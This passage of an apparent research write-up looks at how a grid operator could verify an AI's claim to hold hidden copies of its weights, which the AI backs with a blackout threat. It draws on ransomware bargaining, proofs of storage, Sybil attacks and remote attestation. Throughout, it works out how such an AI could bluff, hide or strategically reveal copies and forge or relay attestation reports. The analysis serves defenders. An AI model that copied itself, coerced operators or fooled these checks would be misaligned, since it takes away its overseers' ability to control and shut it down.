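| 7.5 | Gangs with the data | 6.95 | 1.95 | 4.95 |

Credible proof lets gangs with the data charge more and forces the others to charge less, but the average ransom stays at 5.6. The gangs' average payoff rises by 1 only because the 40% without data stop spending 2.5 each on false proof. Victims lose as much as before because the gangs always charge as much as they can get.

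The more worrying change is that stealing data becomes more rewarding when victims can trust the proof. Having the data is then worth 5 to a gang, compared with only 1.5 when every gang sends proof, whether or not it has the data. The 1.5 comes from real proof costing less than false proof.

Meurs and colleagues also suggest making real proof more expensive, for example by demanding large amounts of evidence. In the same example, where false proof costs 7.5, raising the cost of real proof from 1 to 2 cuts the average payoff to 4.35. But a defender who demands too much evidence may get none. If real proof costs more than 6, gangs stop sending it, victims keep paying because of the 60% risk, and the average payoff rises to 5.55.

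The grid operator is in a different position from these victims because the AI makes one fixed demand, whatever the operator believes. With the earlier numbers, an operator without good evidence refuses everyone and loses 20 on average. With a demonstration that only AIs with copies can give, it gives in only to the 20% that have them, losing 25 each time. Its average loss falls to 0.2 × 25 = 5, so a test that is hard to fake helps the operator a lot. As with the gangs, though, AIs have more reason to make copies if operators always give in to proven ones.

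### A cheap test, and a reputation

In one of the 237 ransomware chats that Meurs and colleagues analysed in 2025, a gang called Akira offered a better demonstration than a file list. It first said that it was preparing a list of the data it had taken. After the victim replied, Akira admitted that it had taken none, and offered instead to decrypt two or three of the victim's files to prove that it could restore the rest.

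Test decryption is a nearly ideal demonstration. It takes almost no effort for a gang with the key, a gang without the key can't do it if the encryption is sound, and it doesn't help the victim recover the remaining files. But it proves only that the gang has a working key, not that it stole data. The equivalent for hidden copies would be a task that only an AI with a working copy could complete, and that revealed nothing about where the copy was.

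Gangs can also rely on their reputations. Investigators sometimes treat a gang's record of stealing data as a reason to believe its latest claim, even when they find no trace of theft. Among 119 victims who paid, Meurs and colleagues found three who never received a key and nine whom the gang asked for more money. They think such cheating is fairly rare because it would make future victims less willing to pay. One victim received only one of three keys, then got the other two by pointing out that withholding them would damage the gang's reputation.

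*Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) models a gang with two kinds of reputation, one for keeping its promises and one for carrying out its threats. If victims refuse to pay, the gang punishes them partly to make its next threat more credible. An AI that claims hidden copies for the first time has no such record. It also has less reason to build one unless it expects to survive the first blackout it causes, since a reputation for causing blackouts helps only if the AI is still running to make another threat.

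### When proof gives the copy away

The ransomware model applies to hidden copies only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest on kD, the cost of honest proof. A gang risks little by showing that it has stolen files, because the victim can't take them back and the gang can store them in several places. For an AI, this cost includes the risk of losing the copy, because any message the copy sends gives investigators something to trace.

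Military planners face the same problem. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) contrast nuclear weapons with cyberattacks. A country can display its nuclear missiles because its enemies have no effective defence against them, and knowing about the missiles makes those enemies more cautious. Cyberattacks rely on weaknesses that the target doesn't know about but could fix if the attacker revealed what it can do. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore argue that cyberattacks are better used than threatened.

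Gartzke and Lindsay give the example of CANOPY WING, an American programme described in documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained during the Cold War. It reportedly included ways to jam Soviet military communications just before an attack and to imitate commanders' voices with computers. They argue that the United States would have had only one chance to use such methods, because the Soviet Union would have rebuilt its systems afterwards. Showing Soviet leaders proof of the methods to win a concession would probably have wasted that chance.

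A hidden copy resembles a cyberattack if a lead would let the operator destroy it, and a nuclear missile if the operator could do nothing even with full knowledge. In the first case, giving real proof can harm an AI more than forging proof would harm a bluffer. Suppose real proof makes permanent loss 30 percentage points more likely, which counts as a loss of 30 on the earlier scale, while being believed saves the AI only the 20 it would lose by dropping its demand. A bluffer loses 5 by forging some records. The AI with the copy then keeps quiet, and only a bluffer would gain by offering evidence. An operator who knows this will ignore the evidence, so the bluffer has no reason to forge it either.

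The same is true whenever kD is above kN, because a separating demonstration has to be worth more than kD and less than kN. Meurs and colleagues assume that kD is below kN, so their proofs do not cover this case. Suppose, as they do, that the receiver attributes any unexpected move to the type of sender with the most to gain from it. The only stable outcome here is then that nobody offers proof, and the operator keeps its starting estimate of 20%. If an AI did offer such proof, the operator should suspect a bluff.

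A test that nobody could fake would not fix this on its own. It would make kN enormous, but the AI with the copy would still lose 30 to gain 20, so it would refuse the test. The test also has to reveal little about the copy's location.

The example may even make proof look easier than it is, because being believed could be worth less to an AI with copies than to a bluffer. After a refusal, an AI with a 90% reliable copy can go ahead with the blackout and expect to lose only 10, while a bluffer has to back down and loses 20. A demonstration would then separate the two only if the AI with the copy lost less than 10 by making it and the bluffer lost more than 20.

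Gartzke and Lindsay also worry about a country that secretly disables part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. The enemy, unaware of the loss, may keep making threats it can no longer carry out. An operator who quietly deletes the hidden copy creates a similar danger, because the AI still believes it has a backup and may go ahead with the blackout. The operator should probably tell the AI that the copy is gone, but the AI may take this for a bluff too, and proving it might show the AI how investigators found the copy.

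### When an AI can afford to reveal a copy

The risk of exposure does not always stop an actor from proving that it has a secret capability. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) studied when states reveal military capabilities that depend on secrecy. A state loses some military advantage by revealing such a capability, but it gains nothing politically from one that nobody knows about. Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the adversary could counter it.

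For an AI, duplication means having spare copies. Suppose the AI expects to need its copies eventually, each copy has an independent 10% chance of failing, and the AI proves its claim by giving one up. Losing everything still scores −100.

| Copies at the start | Chance of losing everything before the proof | Chance after the proof | Cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 90 |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 9 |
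| 3 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 |

If being believed is worth 20 regardless of how many copies the AI has, an AI with one copy should stay silent, while an AI with two or three can benefit from revealing one. An operator who sees the AI give up a copy this way should therefore suspect that it has others, which would remain after the revealed copy is shut down.

Spare copies help less if finding one leads investigators to the rest, for instance because they share an account. If there is a 25% chance of this, the AI loses about 26 instead of 0.9 by revealing one of three copies, and that is more than it gains. Shared dependencies between copies therefore make it harder for an AI to prove its claim.

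The other favourable case is a copy the operator could do nothing about, such as one in a country whose government refuses to cooperate. If the weights had already leaked to the public, the AI could point this out without losing anything and anyone could check, but that would show only that the weights exist outside the data centre.

States can also reveal part of a capability. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's work in *Article Review 145*, points out that a navy can show that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret. Similarly, an AI would want to show that a copy works without revealing where it is. How far this is possible depends on the test, since even a correct answer has to reach the operator somehow, and its route could reveal the copy's location.

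Experts differ on whether such revelations make sense in a crisis, which is when the blackout threat would arise. Green and Long's argument is about long peacetime rivalries. Holmes notes that secrecy is especially valuable in a crisis, when a watchful enemy could adapt to whatever it learned. But Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, writes that a state in a crisis might reveal a secret capability to substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The AI's threat is a case of brinkmanship, so the second reason could apply. However, an AI with a single hidden copy would risk its whole reserve by revealing it, while a state that reveals one weapon usually has others.

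Too much secrecy can also weaken a threat. Holmes warns that a completely hidden weapon may perform badly, or not work at all, because its owners never practise using it under realistic conditions. An AI that avoids all contact with its copy to keep it hidden can't find out whether the copy has failed. After months without contact, it might put the copy's chance of surviving below the 80% that makes the blackout threat worth carrying out.

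## Testing from a distance how many copies exist

Companies that pay for cloud storage have a problem much like the grid operator's. The provider promises to keep several copies of a file on machines the customer never sees. Cryptographers have designed tests to check such promises. The tests are good at showing that a distant machine has a file, but much worse at showing how many copies exist or whether one event could destroy them all.

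### Checking for a single copy

Suppose the AI's developer has the original weights and wants to know whether a distant machine has them too. Dividing the file into numbered blocks and asking for a random selection is quicker than asking for the whole file. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, consider a server that has damaged 1% of a file with 10,000 blocks. Asking for 460 random blocks exposes the damage more than 99% of the time, because the chance that all 460 are intact is about 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or just under 1%. The same number works for much larger files, such as a terabyte of weights divided into about 15 million blocks of 64 kilobytes.

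The machine can combine the blocks with a random number that the developer has just chosen, run them through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and send the fingerprint rather than the blocks themselves. The developer does the same calculation with its own copy and compares the results. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can work out the answers in advance and then delete the weights.

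Tests like this are called proofs of data possession. In the version Ateniese and colleagues designed, customers compute a tag for every block and store the tags with the file, and can then delete their own copy. In 2007, Juels and Kaliski proposed a closely related test, the proof of retrievability, which is meant to show that the customer could get the whole file back. A spot check would usually miss a single damaged byte, so the customer adds an error-correcting code to the file beforehand. The code repairs small amounts of damage, and a spot check will probably catch any damage too large for it to repair.

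An AI that copied its own weights would probably have neither the tags nor the code. The developer would therefore have to use the simple version and compare the answers with the original. The grid operator has no original, so it would need the developer's help.

A correct answer shows that whatever sent it could read the exact weights. This doesn't show that a hidden copy exists, because the AI in the data centre may be able to read its own weights and supply the answer. The developer first has to cut off the data centre or otherwise rule it out as the source. A correct answer is then close to proof that the weights exist elsewhere, though the machine that answered may be unable to run them.

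A missing answer shows much less. Storage providers have agreed to answer, so Ateniese and colleagues treat silence as data loss. An AI has made no such agreement and may stay silent to protect its copy. A wrong answer is also inconclusive. If the AI had rounded its weights to run on cheaper hardware, the copy would fail the test but might still work.

### Using speed to count disks

Counting copies is harder, because a machine with one copy of a file can send it three times. Questioning three machines doesn't solve this. *PIEs*, by Cecchetti, Fisch and colleagues, describes three servers that should each keep a copy but secretly keep only one between them. When the customer questions the second or third server, it fetches the answer from the first. In the running example, the AI might present three outside machines as backups while all three fetched their answers from the data centre.

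Even three real copies may all sit on one disk. In *How to Tell if Your Cloud Files Are Vulnerable to Drive Crashes*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2011) looked for a way to detect this from outside. They explain their method, RAFT (Remote Assessment of Fault Tolerance), with a story about pizza.

A fraternity wants to know whether its pizza shop has really bought a second oven. Each oven bakes two pizzas in ten minutes. The fraternity orders 24 pizzas, which should take an hour with two ovens and two hours with one. It chooses odd combinations of toppings so that the shop can't reheat pizzas it made earlier. The shop is a 15-minute drive away and delivers the order in an hour and 20 minutes, so the fraternity concludes that it has two ovens.

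Hard disks have a similar speed limit, because a mechanical arm has to move before the disk can read a block from a new place. The researchers found that reading a random block took about 6 milliseconds on average. Suppose one disk needs a second to read 100 random blocks. If a provider returns them in half a second, it has probably spread the file over at least two disks.

Spreading a file out does not make it safe, however. If half of the file is on each disk, losing either disk destroys it. The customer and provider therefore agree in advance how much extra data to store and which disk should hold each block. They use an erasure code, which expands a file of *m* blocks into *n* blocks, any *m* of which are enough to rebuild it. To spread the file evenly over *c* disks and survive the loss of any *t* of them, they need

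n = mc / (c − t).

With 1,000 original blocks, three disks and one tolerated failure, *n* is 1,000 × 3 / 2 = 1,500, so each disk holds 500. If one fails, the other two still have the 1,000 blocks needed. Surviving two failures would take 3,000 blocks, as much as three full copies.

The customer then asks for one random block from each disk. An honest provider reads all three at once, but a provider with only two disks has to read two blocks from the same disk, which takes longer. One such delay is too small to measure reliably, so the test repeats the step many times. The contents of the blocks in each step determine which blocks come next, so the provider can't look ahead and read them in a more convenient order.

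Bowers and colleagues compared an honest three-disk system with a cheating two-disk one, running the test 200 times on each for every file size:

| File size | Steps in the test | Extra time the two-disk system needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 10 | No reliable difference |
| 100 MB | 100 | 14 milliseconds |
| 1 GB | 175 | Almost 400 milliseconds |
| 10 GB | 250 | Nearly 1 second |

The smallest file fitted into the disks' built-in memory, so the arms hardly had to move. The researchers allow for internet delays that vary by up to 300 milliseconds, so the test works for 100-megabyte files only if the connection is steady. The weights of a large AI would easily be big enough for the test.

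They also tried a version of the test on Mozy, a commercial backup service. After uploading a 64-gigabyte file, they asked for 500 random pieces and got them back in 2.449 seconds. A fast disk in their own laboratory took 3.451 seconds. Mozy had confirmed that it used only rotating disks, so it was probably reading from at least two of them. A file split across two disks without any spare data would have been just as fast, so the result doesn't show that Mozy could survive a disk failure. They say in the introduction that the experiment confirms this, but later claim only that the file was on several disks.

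### Why RAFT would not catch a bluffing AI

RAFT assumes a provider that cuts corners to save money and so would not buy a faster disk just to pass the test. In 2011, solid-state drives cost more than $2 a gigabyte, compared with about $0.07 for hard disks. A bluffing AI bargaining over a grid might pay the difference. It may not need to, because RAFT also assumes that none of the file is in fast memory when the test starts, and a running AI normally keeps its weights there. One machine could then answer as quickly as a row of disks.

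The test can detect some cheats that use extra storage. Bowers and colleagues tried one that put the entire encoded file on each of three disks, so that it could always send the extra request to whichever disk finished first. This took three times the necessary storage, but 100 steps were still enough to distinguish it from an honest four-disk system more than 95% of the time.

They also explain why no efficient test can catch a provider that wants the file to be fragile. Such a provider can encrypt every block and keep the key on one extra disk. When a customer runs the test, the provider reads the key once and decrypts blocks as it needs them, which takes hardly any longer than reading unencrypted blocks. The provider passes the test, but the file is lost if the disk with the key fails.

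Neither a storage provider nor an AI that wants to survive has much reason to do this. But an AI might accidentally make its copies fragile by encrypting them for secrecy and keeping the only key in the data centre. The copies would then pass a test today but be useless after the blackout. This is one way an AI could bluff without knowing it.

### Making extra copies slow to fake

A proof of replication tries to show that a provider devotes separate storage to each copy, whatever kind of disk it uses. *Scaling Proof-of-Replication for Filecoin Mining*, by Fisch, Bonneau and colleagues, describes a method for Filecoin, a network that pays people to store files. The provider gives each copy its own identifier, mixes the identifier into the file, and runs the result through an encoding that is slow to perform but quick to reverse. The encoded copies look unrelated, although each contains the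 whole file.

The customer then asks for random blocks of every encoded copy and rejects late answers. A provider that kept only the first copy could quickly recover the original file from it, but would have to run the slow encoding again to produce a block of the second copy. In one example, encoding a block takes ten minutes and the customer checks every five minutes, so a provider that starts encoding when the request arrives is too late.

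The delay has to apply to every block, because a cheat with many processors could recreate all the requested blocks at the same time. This makes large files slow to prepare. For a one-gigabyte file in blocks of 512 bytes, Fisch and colleagues put the encoding time at over 13 days on a machine that can do little in parallel. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take more than 35 years.

Making each block depend on the one before it allows a much shorter delay per block, since a cheating provider can't work on the whole chain at once. But the provider could then store only every tenth block and rebuild any missing one in at most nine steps. Fisch and colleagues therefore link each block to several earlier ones, in a pattern chosen so that deleting a substantial share of the blocks always leaves a long chain to rebuild. Cecchetti and colleagues developed this idea to within a factor of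 four of the best possible efficiency, by one measure. They conclude that the computing costs still appear to make public storage networks like Filecoin uneconomic for most data.

A proof of replication still can't show that a file would survive an accident. According to *PoReps* (Fisch, 2018), such proofs can demonstrate possession unconditionally but can't guarantee that the data is stored redundantly. The reason is the same as for RAFT. Suppose a provider has three properly encoded copies and uses the first 256 bits of the first copy as a key to encrypt everything else. It can undo the encryption almost instantly, so it still passes the tests, but damage to those 256 bits would now destroy all three copies.

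A better question can't get around this, because the provider can always convert its data back before answering. Fisch instead aims for a weaker guarantee, that a provider can't save a significant amount by storing the data in some other way. This is reasonable for a business that would store three good copies if that were the cheapest way to get paid.

A bluffing AI would spend very little on storage compared with what it stands to gain. At the 2011 price of $0.07 a gigabyte, disks for three one-terabyte copies would cost $210. If the AI can also do the encoding, it can store three encoded copies in its own data centre and pass the test without cheating. The proof would be sound, since the AI would be using the storage, but all three copies would go down in the blackout. Fisch and colleagues themselves point out that the copies in a proof of replication may all be on one hard drive.

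An AI with hidden copies would probably pass in the same way, because encoding the hidden copies would mean contacting each one and risking exposure. AIs with and without hidden copies might then pass about equally often, in which case the result would have a likelihood ratio near 1 on whether hidden copies exist, however strong the cryptography.

### Copies that the defender prepares

The time limit is necessary because the provider knows how to make the encoded copies. If the customer makes them with a secret, the provider can't recreate a deleted copy, however much time it has. The simplest way to do this is for the customer to encrypt a file under three different keys, upload the three results and run a proof of possession on each. But, as Cecchetti and colleagues note, only the owner of the keys can then read the file.

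*Proofs of Replicated Storage Without Timing Assumptions* (Damgård, Ganesh and Orlandi, 2018) describes a scheme that avoids this problem. It uses a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute in one direction but hard to reverse without a secret. The customer uses the secret to produce several different encodings of the file. Anyone can turn an encoding back into the file, but nobody without the secret should be able to recreate the encodings.

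Garg, Lu and Waters (2020), in *New Techniques in Replica Encodings with Client Setup*, showed that the argument for the scheme's security was flawed because it made assumptions about what a cheating provider would store. They constructed a counterexample that exploited those assumptions, then proved that the same design is secure in an idealised mathematical model if it uses enough rounds of encoding. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to both the number of copies and the number of blocks, so large files need many more.

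Customers get a stronger guarantee against a provider that doesn't care about costs if they prepare the copies themselves. Armknecht, Barman and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mirror* that if the provider makes the copies, a determined cheat can keep only the original and rerun the copying procedure before every answer. If the customer uploads separately encrypted versions, even a cheat with plenty of money has to store them all. But this is more work for the customer, who must upload at least 40 gigabytes to store a 10-gigabyte file and three extra copies.

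This solution is useless for hidden copies because the developer would have had to encode the weights before they were copied, and an AI that secretly copied its own weights would not have asked for that. The developer could encode weights now and send them to the places where the AI says its backups are, but this would create the copies that the developer hopes don't exist. The method suits official backups, for example if the developer wants to check that a cloud company is really storing three of them.

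Even then, the test shows only how much storage the company is using. The company could keep all three versions in one building, or re-encrypt them all under a single key of its own.

### One machine posing as many

Suppose the AI gives the operator the network addresses of ten supposed copies, and all ten answer questions intelligently. A single AI could be behind all of them. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that it is practically impossible to prevent in a large network unless a trusted authority verifies each participant's identity.

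He starts from the fact that strangers on a network can prove they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as each storing a large amount of random data or solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so a participant with ten times the resources can pass as ten. Suppose a working copy needs 8 processors, and the operator gives every supposed copy a puzzle that keeps 8 processors busy for a minute. A data centre with 8,000 processors could answer as 1,000 copies.

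The operator also has to test all the copies at once. If it questions them one after another, a single machine can answer for each in turn and so imitate any number of copies. Letting copies vouch for each other doesn't help, because a party that has already passed as enough copies can vouch for as many more as it likes.

The operator can still learn something by asking for more work than the known data centre could do. If the data centre can solve at most 1,000 puzzles a minute and the AI returns 1,500, it must have the equivalent of at least 4,000 more processors elsewhere. However, rented processors can solve puzzles without the AI's weights, so this shows only that the AI has outside resources.

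A trusted authority would settle the matter more directly. A cloud company could confirm that two accounts are on different machines, and some hardware has built-in keys that can identify the machine. But an AI with hidden copies has good reason to refuse these checks, since the cloud company could also help the operator shut the copies down.

More recent work removes part of the Sybil problem for storage. In *Decentralized Data Archival*, Shi, Silver and Mu designed a network for preserving large public datasets. Its guarantees hold even if one party controls every account. A party that claims to provide ten units of storage but has only four should pass about 40% of random checks. The checks should come at unpredictable times, or the party could rebuild missing data just before each one and delete it afterwards.

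This makes it harder to claim more storage than one has, but the limit that Fisch found still applies. Shi and colleagues also rely on encodings that take time to recreate. They guarantee that storing the data honestly is within a small margin of the most profitable choice, which matters little to an AI that isn't trying to save money. Their network also needs somebody to make the data available to everyone who joins, which no developer would do with weights it was trying to contain.

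### Testing where the copies are

The operator cares more about whether any of the AI's storage would survive the blackout than about how much it uses. Timing can help because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. An answer that comes back within 10 milliseconds must therefore come from at most 1,500 kilometres away. Fisch and colleagues mention that distance limits like this could be combined with proofs of retrievability to check whether two servers in different places each have a copy of a file.

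Suppose the AI says it has a copy near Tokyo, 6,000 kilometres from the data centre. The developer could use a computer in Tokyo to request 460 random blocks of the weights, one at a time, allowing 10 milliseconds for each. A machine that had to fetch the blocks from the data centre would need at least 40 milliseconds each time. If nearly all the answers are correct and on time, almost all of the weights must be within 1,500 kilometres of Tokyo. The developer doesn't have to switch off the data centre for this test.

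The developer can count copies by running the test in Tokyo, Frankfurt and São Paulo at the same moment. No machine could be close enough to two of these cities to pass both tests, so if all three tests succeed, there are at least three sets of weights, each in a different building. Buying faster disks or more processors for one data centre would not help a bluffer, because they don't shorten the distance to the other cities.

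Slow answers prove nothing, however, because a real copy might look much further away than it is. When Bowers and colleagues sent signals from Boston to Santa Clara, California, and back, the trip took at least 86 milliseconds, although light could have covered the distance in about 30. If the copy is on an ordinary hard disk, reading each block also takes about 6 of the 10 milliseconds.

The main obstacle is again the risk of exposure, because passing the test narrows down where the copy is and the answers may be traceable. The developer can make the test reveal less about the copy's location by allowing more time. With a limit of 30 milliseconds, the copy could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometres of Tokyo, which still excludes the data centre. However, allowing more time doesn't make the answers any harder to trace.

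Suppose the operator puts the chance that the weights exist outside the data centre at 20%. Suppose also that only 30% of AIs with outside copies would agree to the test and pass it, because of the risk of exposure, and that 1% of AIs without them would pass because of some mistake in the set-up. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises the chance to 88%. A failure or refusal lowers it only to 15%, because most AIs with copies would also fail or refuse.

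Passing the test would show that a copy is out of reach of the local blackout, which counting disks cannot show. But the copies in Tokyo, Frankfurt and São Paulo might still share a cloud account or a decryption key, and there might be no hardware nearby that could run them.

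## What remote attestation can certify about a hidden machine

A storage test can show that a distant machine has the AI's weights, but not that it is running them. Remote attestation can show that it is. Certain chips record which software a computer has loaded and sign the record with a secret key, so that someone far away can check it. Companies use this to check rented servers before sending them confidential data. An AI could use it to show that its hidden copies are running, but would usually have to reveal which chips they are running on.

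### How the check works

Suppose the developer wants to know whether a distant server has loaded a particular program. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. As the server starts, each piece of software measures the next one before running it. A measurement is a hash, the same kind of short fingerprint that the storage tests use.
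3. The developer sends the server a random number that it has just chosen.
4. The chip signs a report containing the random number and the measurements.
5. The developer follows the chain of certificates from the report back to the manufacturer, checks the random number, and compares the measurements with the ones it expected.

The random number prevents the server from sending an old report. But as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, it proves only that the chip signed the report after the developer chose the number. The measurements may date from when the server started, and the software can change right after the chip signs.

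A fingerprint is also useless unless the developer knows which program it belongs to. If the AI wrote its own software for running hidden copies, its fingerprint won't match any on the developer's list. The AI would have to hand over the code so the developer could read it and compute the fingerprint independently.

Many ordinary computers do this with a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that stores the measurements and signs the reports. Parno writes in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* that designers protected TPMs only against software attacks to keep them cheap. Someone who physically controls the computer can extract the signing key.

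In a confidential virtual machine, the server's main processor encrypts and isolates everything the customer runs, so that the cloud company's software can't read it. Intel and AMD both sell processors that do this. Arm has designed a version, but *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) used an emulator because it had no production hardware to test. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), Intel's processors can also record software that the virtual machine loads after it starts, while AMD's record only the launch. A program often loads a model's weights after the launch, so AMD's record would not cover them. The program could hash the weights itself and put the result in a part of the report that users can fill in, but the developer would then have to trust the program.

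Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own reports. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* describes a test on Google's cloud that combined reports from Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, using Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation services. A developer checking a hidden copy would need both reports and would have to be sure they came from the same server.

### Ten reports from ten chips

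Suppose the operator challenges the AI to prove its claim, and the AI returns valid reports from ten different chips, each showing the same fingerprint for the loaded model. The developer confirms that the fingerprint matches the AI's weights. If nobody has stolen the chips' keys, ten genuine chips had that model loaded when the operator asked.

Ten reports may all describe a single copy if they come from GPUs that share the work of running one large model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them couldn't hold even one full copy of a model with a terabyte of weights, which would need at least 13.

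Rezabek and colleagues point out that the reports certify what code is running but not where. All ten chips could therefore be in the data centre that the operator already knows about.

The operator may be able to rule this out, because reports from Intel and AMD processors come with an identifier unique to the processor. The data centre's owner can compare the ten identifiers with its inventory. If the inventory is complete and none of them match, copies are running elsewhere. That would establish the first three of the five statements in the AI's claim: the weights exist outside, they are on suitable hardware, and a copy is already running.

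The operator should challenge all ten chips at the same moment. Resetting an Intel processor to its factory state changes one of its identifiers, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are protected areas such as confidential virtual machines.) If the operator collected the reports one at a time and relied on that identifier, it might count the same processor twice, before and after a reset.

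Ten chips outside the data centre may still share a building, a power supply, an owner or a cloud account. The measurements cover software, so they can't show whether the chips share any of these.

The copies may also disappear soon after the test. An AI could rent ten machines for an hour, pass the test and then run out of money. The operator could repeat the test at unpredictable times, but each repeat would increase the AI's risk of exposure.

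Finally, the reports don't show that the copies have the access needed to attack the grid, or that they would want to. The fingerprint identifies the weights, but not necessarily the instructions and messages that a copy has received since it started. A copy that has spent the past month translating manuals may know nothing about the threat.

### Reports that come from another machine

In 2008, Parno described the cuckoo attack, which misuses genuine reports. Alice wants to know whether the computer in front of her is safe, so she asks its TPM for a report. Malware on the computer forwards her request to a second computer that the attacker owns. The second computer has a real TPM and clean software, so it sends back a valid report. Alice checks the report and wrongly concludes that her own computer is safe. The manufacturer's certificate doesn't help her, because it shows only that the key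 belongs to a genuine TPM, not that this TPM is the one in her computer.

The AI could do something similar by giving the operator ten network addresses in ten cities that all forward the random numbers to chips in the data centre. The reports would be genuine, but there would be no copies at the ten addresses. Comparing the identifiers with the inventory would catch this. If the inventory is incomplete, the operator can try timing the answers, as in the storage test in Tokyo.

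*Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) traces this idea, known as distance bounding, to Brands and Chaum in 1994. It can protect cars with wireless keys from thieves who relay the signal from a key inside the owner's house. The car sends the key a series of challenges and times the replies. The key can be no further away than

speed of light × (response time − processing time) / 2.

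Distance bounding requires a good estimate of the processing time. Parno thought it was infeasible with the TPMs of 2008, because they took half a second or more to sign and the time varied considerably. If the signing time is uncertain by 100 milliseconds, the distance is uncertain by 15,000 kilometres.

Newer chips are faster, but *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) still found their signing times too variable for distance-bounding protocols, which tolerate errors of only several nanoseconds. Each nanosecond of error changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres, which matters when checking whether a key is beside the car. But the operator only needs to tell Tokyo from a data centre 6,000 kilometres away, so errors of several milliseconds are tolerable.

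A confidential virtual machine could probably avoid the slow signature. The software inside it could create a new key and include the public half in its report. Once the developer had checked the report, the software could use the new key to answer timed questions directly. With the same 10-millisecond limit as the storage test in Tokyo, this test could show that a copy was running nearby, not only that the weights were there.

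Knowing the distance still wouldn't identify the machine. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* points out that distance is enough only if a single device is within range, and a great many computers are within 1,500 kilometres of Tokyo. Two copies that both pass the distance check could be in the same rack.

Timing also doesn't protect against stolen keys. Parno notes that an attacker who has extracted a TPM's key can give it to the malware on Alice's computer, and the malware can then imitate the TPM without using the network.

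### Stolen keys and forged reports

In 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that defeat the protections of server processors if the attacker has physical access to the machine. An attacker who obtains a processor's attestation key can sign reports about software that the processor never ran.

According to the Ritual engineer's post, the equipment for WireTap and TEE.fail costs about $1,000 each. Extracting a key took less than 45 minutes with WireTap and about 15 minutes with TEE.fail. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join a blockchain project's test network and receive its secret. The TEE.fail researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed Intel's checks at the highest trust level. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work outside the protected environment, so GPU reports from a hidden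 copy need the same caution.

The manufacturers have mostly declined to fix this. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that such attacks were outside the scope of its memory encryption, although a feature on some newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

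A later attack may be more relevant to AI because it needs no physical access to a server, only control of the software that runs it, which an AI might gain. Tom's Hardware reported that researchers had found a flaw in AMD processors, called Fabricked, that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* bulletin rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10 and says that AMD has released or scheduled fixes. Developers can protect themselves by rejecting reports from processors with outdated firmware.

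Some claims of stolen keys are more worrying than others. On March 31, 2026, a researcher said he had extracted an important key from an Intel Gemini Lake system. Intel (2026) replied that he appeared to be extending older research and that his test systems lacked the latest mitigations.

An attacker can use a stolen key to impersonate only one chip because, as Sakurai explains, the manufacturer's certificates tie each key to the identifier of the chip it came from. To forge ten reports with ten identifiers, a bluffing AI would need keys from ten processors. Extracting all ten with TEE.fail would take about two and a half hours and require a person with access to the machines, so the AI would need a human accomplice or a supply of keys that somebody else had stolen.

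How much the ten reports should count depends on how likely the operator thinks this is. Suppose the operator starts at 20% and the inventory check finds no matches. Suppose also that a quarter of the AIs with outside copies could and would send such reports:

| AIs without outside copies that could send ten forged reports | Likelihood ratio of the reports | Chance of outside copies after the reports |
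|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 250 | 98% |
| 1% | 25 | 86% |
| 5% | 5 | 56% |
| 25% | 1 | 20% |

The percentages in the first column are guesses, and the 2025 attacks are a good reason to guess higher than before.

### Whether the AI should identify its chips

One response to physical attacks is to check who hosts the machine, since a server in a guarded data centre is much harder to tamper with than one in a basement. But according to the Ritual engineer, nothing in a report from an Intel-based confidential virtual machine on Google's cloud showed that Google was hosting it. The engineer could run Google's published firmware at home and get a report that looked the same. Reports from Microsoft's cloud, however, do lead back to a Microsoft certificate.

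*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out Intel's draft format for a statement that ties a processor's identifier to its owner's name. The owner, or somebody who vouches for the owner, signs the statement. Intel's software makes these statements valid for five years by default, so one could still be valid after the owner no longer controls the machine, if nobody revoked it. Sakurai proposes a similar scheme that also covers AMD and Arm processors and adds only about 5 milliseconds to the check. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a registry that links processors to physical locations, using evidence such as visits by its members.

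If such records showed that the AI's ten processors belonged to five well-known companies on three continents, forgery would be much less likely, and the copies would clearly not share one building or owner, although they might still share other dependencies. But the operator would also learn from the records which companies to call.

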